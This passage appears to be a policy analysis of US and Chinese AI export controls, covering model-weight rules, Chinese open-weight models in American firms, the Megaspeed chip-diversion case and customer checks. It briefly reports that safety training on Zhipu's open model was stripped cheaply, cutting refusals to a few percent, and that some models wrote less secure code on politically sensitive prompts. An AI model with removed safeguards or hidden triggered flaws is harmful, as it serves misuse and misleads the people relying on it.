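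Those users could easily replace what they lost. Chinese models have trailed leading American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security, and anyone can download many of them. That lag is a small inconvenience for drafting letters or writing routine code, but it matters more to a distiller. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that older models were a poor substitute.

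A rule based on this evidence would exempt ordinary chat accounts and cover companies tied to a listed country that buy large volumes of access to the newest models. Its threshold would have to apply to a customer's combined use across all accounts, including app subscriptions, because the agencies found Chinese developers sharing premium subscriptions among teams. If each account were counted separately, nearly every account in the Alibaba campaign, at 26 exchanges a day, would fall below any reasonable threshold.

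## Writing the rule for model weights

The only export control the United States has written for model weights was ECCN 4E091, part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026.

### ECCN 4E091

The entry covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security focused on weights because a competent team can often look up or reverse-engineer the rest of a model, including its design and code, but would have to train the model again to reproduce the weights.

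The threshold was high. Even if every chip in DeepSeek's final training run for V3 had worked at its peak 8-bit speed throughout, the total would have been

2.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion operations per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or a fifth of the threshold. A count of training operations also says little about a model that gained its abilities more cheaply, for example through distillation.

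Unlike a country-of-concern list, the control required developers to get a licence before sending covered weights to anyone abroad. BIS planned to judge each application by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 partners, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. An American company's data centre in Brazil could therefore qualify if it met the conditions, but a Brazilian company's office in Belgium could not.

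BIS also claimed authority over some models made abroad. Under US export law, a foreign-made product can need an American licence if its maker used controlled American technology. The regulatory text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* extends this idea to weights by treating a data centre as a plant that produces them. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in France could therefore have needed BIS's permission to send it to India. The provision would have done little about a Chinese laboratory that trained its model in China and kept it there.

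A customer can also create weights on rented chips. BIS published a warning sign, Red Flag 28, for American cloud companies that train a large model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, or it might be helping to break the law, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that the weights control in effect limited what cloud companies could rent to Chinese developers, and that the government reopened this gap in the controls when it dropped the rule.

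The November 2026 rule closed much of that gap abroad. But unless some other restriction applies to it, a company in Shanghai could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, train a model on them and, now that 4E091 is gone, download the weights without a licence.

### What still restricts a transfer

Unpublished weights are now normally classified as EAR99, the category for items that BIS regulates but does not list by name. A company can send an EAR99 item to most countries, including China, without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

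| Restriction | When it applies to weights | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | The recipient is in Cuba, Iran or North Korea | China and most other D:5 countries |
| Entity List | The recipient is a listed company, such as the Chinese AI developer Zhipu | Its separate subsidiaries, at least until January 2027 |
| End-use controls | The developer knows that the weights are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Ordinary commercial buyers |
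| "Is informed" letter | BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence | Every other developer |
| Justice Department data rule | The recipient is a covered person and the model can reproduce Americans' bulk personal data | Models that contain no such data |

An American developer therefore appears able to sell the weights of its best closed model to a private company in Shanghai without breaking any export rule, as long as that company is not on any list. Shipping a single H200 chip to the same company would require a licence and a laboratory test.

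Developers have strong commercial reasons to refuse such a sale, since the weights are among their most valuable assets. BIS could also stop a sale by letter, as it stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but only if it learned of the sale in time. Developers have no general duty to report a sale in advance.

### How weights cross borders

A country list works well when a customer wants to run a model on its own computers, as a foreign bank might if it won't send its records to the developer. The developer makes few such deals, and each is worth a lot of money, so it can research the customer's owners and withhold the weights until it is satisfied. It can also forbid the customer to pass the weights on, as the Justice Department's data rule does for personal data. Such a ban protects weights less well than personal data, because one breach is enough for the developer to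 lose control of the model for good.

More often, a developer keeps the weights itself but stores a copy in a foreign data centre to give nearby customers faster service. BIS accepted in 2025 that American companies might need to do this. A list can keep these copies out of China, but it can't protect them from an intruder or a dishonest employee at a data centre in Singapore. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was an approved company in an allied country. It therefore wanted strict security conditions wherever developers stored the most advanced weights abroad, but since November no export classification for weights has supported them.

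Foreign employees can receive model weights without the file leaving the developer's office. The export rules treat sharing technology or source code with them as an export, but not sharing compiled software. BIS put 4E091, its entry for model weights, in the technology category. Now that the entry is gone, it is less clear which treatment applies.

A country list would be narrower than the June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff of every nationality. But it would still sort engineers by citizenship, which is a poor guide to who might leak the model weights. A better safeguard is to limit how many people can copy the complete weights file, regardless of citizenship.

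No list can prevent the theft of weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. After a theft, the government can prosecute, or put the company that received the weights on the Entity List. Listing may deter a business that still needs American products, but it is unlikely to deter an intelligence service. BIS considered the risk of diversion greater for weights than for chips, because a thief can send copies anywhere instantly.

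### Published weights

A country list depends on someone checking the recipient before a transfer. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them without signing a contract or giving a verifiable name. The developer could block downloads from Chinese IP addresses, but a user in Canada could quickly repost the file elsewhere.

4E091 excluded published weights, as BIS generally does not require licences for published technology. To keep an open model's weights out of China, a government would have to stop the developer from publishing them, which would deny them to everyone else too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats release as irreversible and asks for stronger safeguards beforehand, based on what the model can do and not on who might use it. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open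 Models* (Mitchell, 2026), the US government's voluntary reviews of new models exempted open-weight ones in August 2026, although officials were considering a change.

The exemption matters more as the best open models improve. In a report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a September 2026 test of Zhipu's newest open-weight model. An American developer found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released.

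The committees conclude that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a lag of five months, which is hardly different from six and close to the average of about seven months that Just Security gave for Chinese models since 2023. Even so, if a five-month lag holds, a control on closed weights protects an advantage in hacking for less than half a year before anyone can download a similar model. A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would soon cover models that offer nothing beyond what is already public. A better control would cover only models clearly more capable than the best open ones, and BIS would have to update it several times a year.

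Safeguards don't make up for a developer's lack of control over downloaded weights. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a finding in the committees' report that someone cut the rate at which Zhipu's model refuses harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The provider of a closed model can add a filter when someone finds a new way around its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but Zhipu cannot add one to copies on other people's computers.

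An Entity List entry does little to stop Americans from using a Chinese company's model, because it restricts only what is sent to the company. Zhipu is listed, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled products, yet any American can download its model for free. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing the news outlet Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. That overstates the effect, though a listing might still deter American firms from using a laboratory's models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had not listed any of these developers over distillation by mid-October.

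### Chinese models inside American companies

The House committees want restrictions in the other direction, on Chinese models that Americans use. Their chairmen, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation of three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's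 50 pages and found no accusation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The committees found that Chinese models are already widely used, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the largest open-model repository over the previous year. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the independent ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The committees also attribute much of Chinese developers' progress to distillation, and argue that Beijing subsidises free models to make other countries depend on them.

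In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) counts 12 recommendations from the chairmen. The main restriction would bar Chinese models from federal systems, work on federal contracts, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and regular government testing of Chinese models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products.

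#### Finding the models

Unlike telecommunications equipment, a model needs no official approval before sale, and a company can rename it and build it into another product. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. A federal contractor might use a coding tool without knowing that it was built on one of them. A ban would therefore need the bill of materials first. It would also need a rule on how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one. Without that rule, Anysphere couldn't know whether the ban covered Composer 2.

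The administration was considering a milder approach in November. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. They hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would cost companies less than a ban but has the same weakness, because a company can only disclose what its suppliers tell it.

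#### The case against a wider ban

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment. The two are similar in price, since small carriers also bought Huawei because it was cheap, but much less similar in the danger they pose. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers that US-based companies operate, so its customers' messages need not go to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb already holds. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so banning them from using Chinese models would take no direct revenue from one.

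Removing models should be easier too. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that most other uses could be moved almost at once. DoorDash had an interest in describing its dependence as manageable, but even its longest estimate is far shorter than the time needed to remove Huawei equipment, which carriers had not finished doing by June 2026.

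A hidden fault in the model is a better reason for caution, because running the model on an American server gives no protection against it. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Their report warns that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour. This risk supports keeping these models out of power grids and military software, where one flaw could do serious damage, but it is a weak reason to stop a delivery company from using one to sort photographs of menus.

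A wide ban would also raise costs for start-ups that chose Chinese models because no American one offered the same quality at the price. Many would move to closed American services, as the leading American developers would like. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Smalley interviewed, thinks companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. If he is right, disclosure will change little, and the government will have to offer a cheaper alternative or impose a ban.

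Others would rather support American open models. Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. A bill to promote American open models passed a House subcommittee in September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Subsidies would take longer to work than a ban, but they would give companies American models to switch to.

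### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Unlike a country-of-concern list, which names recipients, the draft lists technologies.

The Chinese draft and 4E091 treat the same transactions in similar ways.

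| Transaction | ECCN 4E091 (removed November 2026) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from partner countries | Covered |
| Foreign use through a website, app or API | No new restriction | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Excluded | Exempt |
| New open-source release | Excluded | Simplified licensing |

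Both governments chose to control model weights but not access to models as a service. For China, this protects the foreign revenue of companies that sell access to their models and keeps those models under Chinese control. The two governments differ most on new open releases. Under China's draft, Beijing could delay or refuse publication of a restricted model, while BIS left the decision to the developer. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

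The draft gives some support to the House chairmen's warning about dependence. If Beijing refused to license a future version of Qwen for release, Airbnb could keep using the copies it has, but it would have to find another supplier for a better model.

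## Finding listed users behind intermediaries

A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip can pay an intermediary in an unlisted country to buy it. The intermediary either sends the chip to China or keeps it in a data centre and rents it out. Until November 2026 the difference mattered because sending the chip to China broke US law, while renting it to a Chinese company mostly did not.

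Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent suspected intermediary. US prosecutors had not announced charges against it by late November 2026. Its public company filings show roughly what a chip exporter could have found out about it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of it as a once-obscure spin-off of a Chinese games company. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited acquired its shares. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became managing director. She gave up that post in November 2023, the same month that Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

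According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed and Swiftdata have the same two officers, a director and a company secretary, both Singapore citizens. Swiftdata shares an address with the secretary, and its filings list its main business as hosting by "non-data centres".

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. But its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investment in 2024, far less than a company would normally report if it had bought billions of dollars of servers with its own cash or a bank loan. Suppliers, leasing companies or customers may therefore have financed most of the purchases, or Megaspeed may have recorded them under another heading. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar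 prepayments linked to rentals of AI computing power, which would fit the first explanation.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

#### The investigation

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the investigation on 16 November. Commerce opened it in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments describe her as chief executive at the time, though she had given up the post of managing director 19 months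 earlier. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025.

The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In October 2025, after The New York Times reported on Megaspeed, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in a public letter to investigate the company's ownership and affiliations, which Commerce had started doing the year before. Singapore's police said the same month that they were also investigating. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing in December 2025.

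Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg traced $787 million of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Some of this hardware may already have been on order. Nvidia also sells many of its data-centre chips to companies that build them into servers, so a buyer that Nvidia refuses can look for another seller with stock.

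Accounts differ on why Commerce paused its own inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that links the pause to Nvidia's lawyer, while *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes it to the prosecutors. Both could be right. Commerce and the Justice Department issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but they mentioned only that the Justice Department had taken the lead.

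#### The listing

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule (Federal Register document 2026-23999) that added seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, and Megaspeed (Thailand). They now need a licence for anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will presume that licence applications should be denied.

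**BIS cites a "significant risk" that these companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that any diversion occurred.** According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The listing is therefore evidence that officials from several departments were worried. It is weak evidence that chips reached China, and BIS did not identify any that had.

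Unlike the others, Apex belongs to Alibaba. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Liang also reports that Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies diverting restricted chips.

Naming companies precisely is difficult. BIS placed PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry counted only two of the seven firms as Malaysian. BIS also had to list Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one because it has suspended its 50 percent rule. If Swiftdata set up another subsidiary in December, the new subsidiary would initially be unlisted.

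### What the tests would have shown in 2023

Bloomberg counts Megaspeed's imports from 2023, when both the company's owner and the American rules changed. The table applies the main attribution tests to Megaspeed's registered ownership, including some tests that the United States adopted later or uses only for data and investment.

| Test | March to November 2023, under Huang Le Limited | From November 2023, under Swiftdata |
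|---|---|---|
| Country of delivery | Not covered in Singapore or Malaysia | Not covered in Singapore or Malaysia |
| Entity List | Not listed | Not listed until November 2026 |
| 50 percent rule | Not covered, as no known owner was on the list | Not covered, as no known owner was on the list |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Depends on where Huang Le Limited had its head office | Not covered if Swiftdata was the top company and had its head office in Singapore |
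| Owner's residence, as in the data rule | Covered if Huang owned at least half and lived mainly in China | Depends on who owned Swiftdata |
| Owner's citizenship, as in the outbound investment rule | Covered if Huang owned at least half and was a Chinese citizen without US citizenship or permanent residence | Depends on who owned Swiftdata |
| Control | Depends on who could direct Huang | Depends on who ran the company and on what terms its customers paid |

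For most of 2023, whether an exporter could sell chips to a company like this one depended only on the country of delivery and the Entity List. The headquarters test took effect in November, just as Swiftdata was taking over. An exporter could have checked the register and shipped the chips in good faith.

The register may not have identified the person in charge. In November 2026 CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) still described Huang as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, and BIS had interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. If she kept control after November 2023, an exporter would have had to look beyond the two officers on the register to find her. Even then, the headquarters test would have covered Megaspeed only if it or a parent company had its head office in a listed country.

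Two other kinds of rule would have done better. One would keep treating a company as Chinese for two or three years after its Chinese owners sell it. If the games company held Megaspeed until March 2023, such a rule would have covered Megaspeed's first chip orders. The other is the licence that BIS now requires for advanced chips going to Singapore or Malaysia, which would have applied to Megaspeed under any owner except an American parent.

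Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, has needed a licence to buy advanced chips itself since November 2023. But the headquarters test would not have connected it to Speedmatrix, even if Apex had paid for the servers, because Apex does not appear in Speedmatrix's chain of owners.

#### Signs visible at the time

An exporter who looked up Megaspeed at the end of 2023 would have found a company with a new name, a new director and its second new owner in a year. Its previous name matched that of a Chinese games business. Its owner was weeks old, and it had no revenue.

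Together, these facts justified asking who owned Swiftdata, who would use the chips and who was paying for them. None of them showed wrongdoing, since many honest cloud companies were new in 2023 and some had come from other industries (the American company CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner).

The stronger signs came later. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts would have alarmed any careful supplier, but the company could not have filed them before 2025. By November 2026, neighbours of its locked Singapore office told AFP that they had seen nobody come or go for months, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). The Thai subsidiary's address was a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space. Liang adds that an interior design firm occupied the address that Swiftdata had registered in April. These visits took place more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so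 they are poor evidence of what the offices were like when Megaspeed was buying.

### Brokers, false papers and public tenders

The two departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Most of these cases are simpler than Megaspeed's because the chips allegedly went to China itself.

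#### Resale through brokers

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, over exports that allegedly began in September 2023 and continued until that month. In the Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that the group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in property. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama supplied the chips. The group allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten servers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. More than $3.89 million came from China to pay for the scheme.

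Janford was an American company buying from another American company, so no export took place until the chips left the country. Janford would have passed a headquarters test. The useful questions were why a property firm wanted 400 data-centre chips and where it would run them.

Three months earlier, federal agents had arrested two Chinese nationals who allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars of chips, including H100s, through a company in El Monte, California, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). The complaint describes shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia that never paid for the goods. Payments came instead from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

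#### False papers

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department says that they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in funds came from China. Prosecutors allege that others in the same network used American warehouses to have Nvidia's labels replaced with those of an invented brand.

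In a much larger case, involving complete servers, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting its products to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers since 2024 and passed many of them on in unmarked boxes. They estimate that about $510 million worth was diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect, to make it look as if the real ones were still in place. Super Micro was not a defendant.

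If the allegations are true, the intermediary's paperwork was good enough to support billions of dollars of orders. Inspectors who only counted the boxes in a data centre would have missed the fraud, because detecting it required checking serial numbers or seeing the machines running.

Singapore has brought a separate case. AsiaOne reports that four people there face fraud charges over chips, in a matter unrelated to Megaspeed.

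#### Universities on the Entity List

Chinese universities that BIS has named sometimes buy restricted chips openly. Reuters searched Chinese tender documents and reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six A100s in May 2023 and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one in December 2022. Both universities were on the Entity List at the time, and the A100 was already restricted.

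Three months later Reuters found that ten Chinese institutions had obtained restricted Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. The chips were inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which little-known Chinese resellers had supplied. The reports did not establish how the resellers got the chips, and some may have been old stock that entered China legally.

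The quantities were tiny compared with Megaspeed's imports. Six A100s are enough for a university research project, but not for training a leading model. But the tenders show that restricted chips were on sale in China to buyers that no American exporter could lawfully supply without a licence. Buying such chips is not illegal in China, so the universities had little reason for secrecy.

### How many chips got through

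Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and sometimes different things.

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range is reasonable because the estimate drew heavily on press reports and so depends on how many cases journalists never heard of.

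The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. If a server with eight chips sold for about half a million dollars, this comes to

$1 billion ÷ $500,000 × 8 = 16,000 chips,

or 64,000 a year at the same pace. As a minimum based on the sales that reporters could trace, it is compatible with the think tank's central estimate.

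The newest figure, SemiAnalysis' December 2026 estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts, works out much higher. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,275 watts once the rest of its server is included. The number of H100s would therefore be

1.5 billion watts ÷ 1,275 watts ≈ 1.2 million

if the estimate covers whole servers, and about 2.1 million if it covers only the chips. Blackwell chips draw more power each, so a mixture of the two would contain fewer chips.

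The think tank's 140,000 a year would add up to only 560,000 over the four years from 2023 to 2026. Either smuggling sped up sharply after 2024 or at least one of the estimates is far off. A large increase is plausible, given the size of the Super Micro case and of Chinese demand, but the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. SemiAnalysis also sells research to investors and companies whose stake in the chip trade gives them an interest in how much smuggling there is.

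Another figure often confused with smuggling is the number of chips exported to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad in the year before BIS's guidance of May 2026. One source in the chip industry put it in the hundreds of thousands, according to *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the guidance suggested such subsidiaries, in places like Malaysia, may have been getting the best American chips.

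FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) interprets the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold these chips illicitly, but many sellers may instead have believed that the requirement had lapsed. The chips may also still be in Malaysia, where a Chinese parent company could use them over a network. Adding this figure to estimates of chips smuggled into China would be a mistake, because it comes from one person and measures sales to subsidiaries, some of which may have been open about who owned them.

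The $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed is the value of its imports, and investigators are trying to establish how much of that hardware later went to China.

### Warning signs the cases share

Several signs recur, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is new to the business or comes from an unrelated one | Megaspeed, the Florida property company | New cloud companies are common, and firms change direction |
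| Someone other than the named customer pays | Megaspeed's reported prepayments, the California case | Parent companies, lenders and large tenants often pay in advance |
| Money for the purchase comes from China | The Florida, California and Texas cases | The buyer has lawful Chinese customers |
| The order is far too large for the buyer's accounts | Megaspeed | Rapid growth on borrowed money |
| The goods go to a freight forwarder instead of a data centre | The California case | Exporters use forwarders every day |
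| Labels or documents describe something else | The Texas case | Clerical error, though not for repeated shipments |
| Owners and officers change shortly before large purchases | Megaspeed | An ordinary sale of the business |

Payment is the most useful of these signs. A smuggler can cheaply register a company with a harmless name in Singapore or Florida, but the Chinese user still has to pay for the chips. Shared payment methods also helped Anthropic trace some API accounts to DeepSeek. But exporters see only the last transfer. If a Chinese company pays an affiliate in Singapore, which pays the intermediary, the exporter receives money from a Singapore bank. The banks can see more of the chain, but they may not know that the payment is for chips.

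A single warning sign is weak evidence, especially in Malaysia or Singapore, where a data centre boom has produced many young companies with large debts and Chinese customers. If exporters refused every customer with one of these features, they would turn away many legitimate customers. Two or three signs together are a better reason to stop a sale, such as when a buyer has no record in computing, cannot explain who is paying and cannot name a data centre.

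The warning signs are least useful after the first sale. The exporter whose chips ended up at the Harbin Institute of Technology may have sold them to an ordinary distributor several resales earlier and seen nothing wrong. Reporters found the institute's purchase because the institute had published it.

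## Checking customers and enforcing the rule

Warning signs help only if someone checks for them before the chips ship or the account opens. US export law makes the seller responsible for checking. Unless a sale needs a licence, BIS gets involved afterwards, and once the chips are abroad the agency depends on help from other governments.

### What a seller is supposed to know

Because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller may believe what its customer says unless something looks wrong, which BIS calls a red flag. If the seller sees a red flag, it must ask questions. If the answers don't settle the matter, it must either drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application.

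The due diligence duty in the November 2026 rule now requires chip exporters and data centres to ask who owns a customer, even when nothing looks wrong.

### The checks in order

#### Identify the customer

A chip distributor handles a small number of large orders, so it can collect registration papers and call the buyer's office. Cloud companies often accept customers who provide only an email address and a payment card.

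In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computers and storage on which customers run their own programs. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses, and verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. The rule would also have required reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and allowed the Commerce Secretary to restrict accounts from a particular country.

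The proposed identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI reports were based on one President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026.

The November rule apparently does not apply to a Shanghai company renting chips in Virginia. The proposal would have let the government learn who that customer was, though the company still wouldn't have needed a licence. Identity checks also do little about a front company with genuine papers.

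#### Trace the owners

A company register normally shows directors and immediate shareholders. To find out who ultimately owns or controls the company, an exporter needs a register of beneficial owners, and most exporters can't search one.

From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which was more than 99% of those covered. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, but they can leave out owners who are US persons. Exporters never had access to these reports, so the change mainly hurts investigators and banks.

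It also weakens one of the newest chip controls. Buyers with an American ultimate parent don't need the licence that BIS now requires for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia still sells its most advanced chips to companies that look American-owned but that Chinese entities control. A front whose ultimate parent is a Delaware company might avoid the licence, and the Treasury no longer collects the name of the person behind that company.

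Other countries differ in who can see their records of company ownership. Britain publishes its register, while Singapore shows similar information only to public agencies. The European Union's top court struck down general public access in 2022, and several member states then closed their registers. Even a government that can demand records may have to investigate who owns a company. Taiwan was investigating 166 cases in September 2026, according to *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026).

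#### If the owners stay hidden

The Affiliates Rule would require a seller to get a licence whenever it can't find out how much of its customer a listed company owns, but BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

Until then the general guidance applies. If a customer won't name its owners, that is a red flag, and the seller must resolve it, go to BIS or decline the sale. National Law Review's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) advised companies to go further and keep screening owners during the suspension, partly because BIS could still list an affiliate by name. It also warned them not to count on completing contracts that ran for years past the end of the suspension.

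#### Ask about the use

The seller next asks what the chips are for, who will use them and where they will run. The best questions have answers that an outsider can confirm. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, it is a red flag if a data centre can't show that it has the power, cooling and space for its order. With their servers, 3,000 H100s draw about 3.8 megawatts before cooling, and the building's owner or the electricity company will know whether the site has that much power.

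#### Screen the answers

Screening means comparing every name the seller has collected with government lists. The US government offers a free search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, that covers its main lists. Differences in spelling can make the search miss a match. A person may also use an English name in one filing and a Chinese name in another, as Megaspeed's Alice Huang did, and a company may have recently changed its name. A seller should therefore also search old names and Chinese characters. Even a thorough search won't flag a customer the government hasn't listed yet.

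#### Watch for changes

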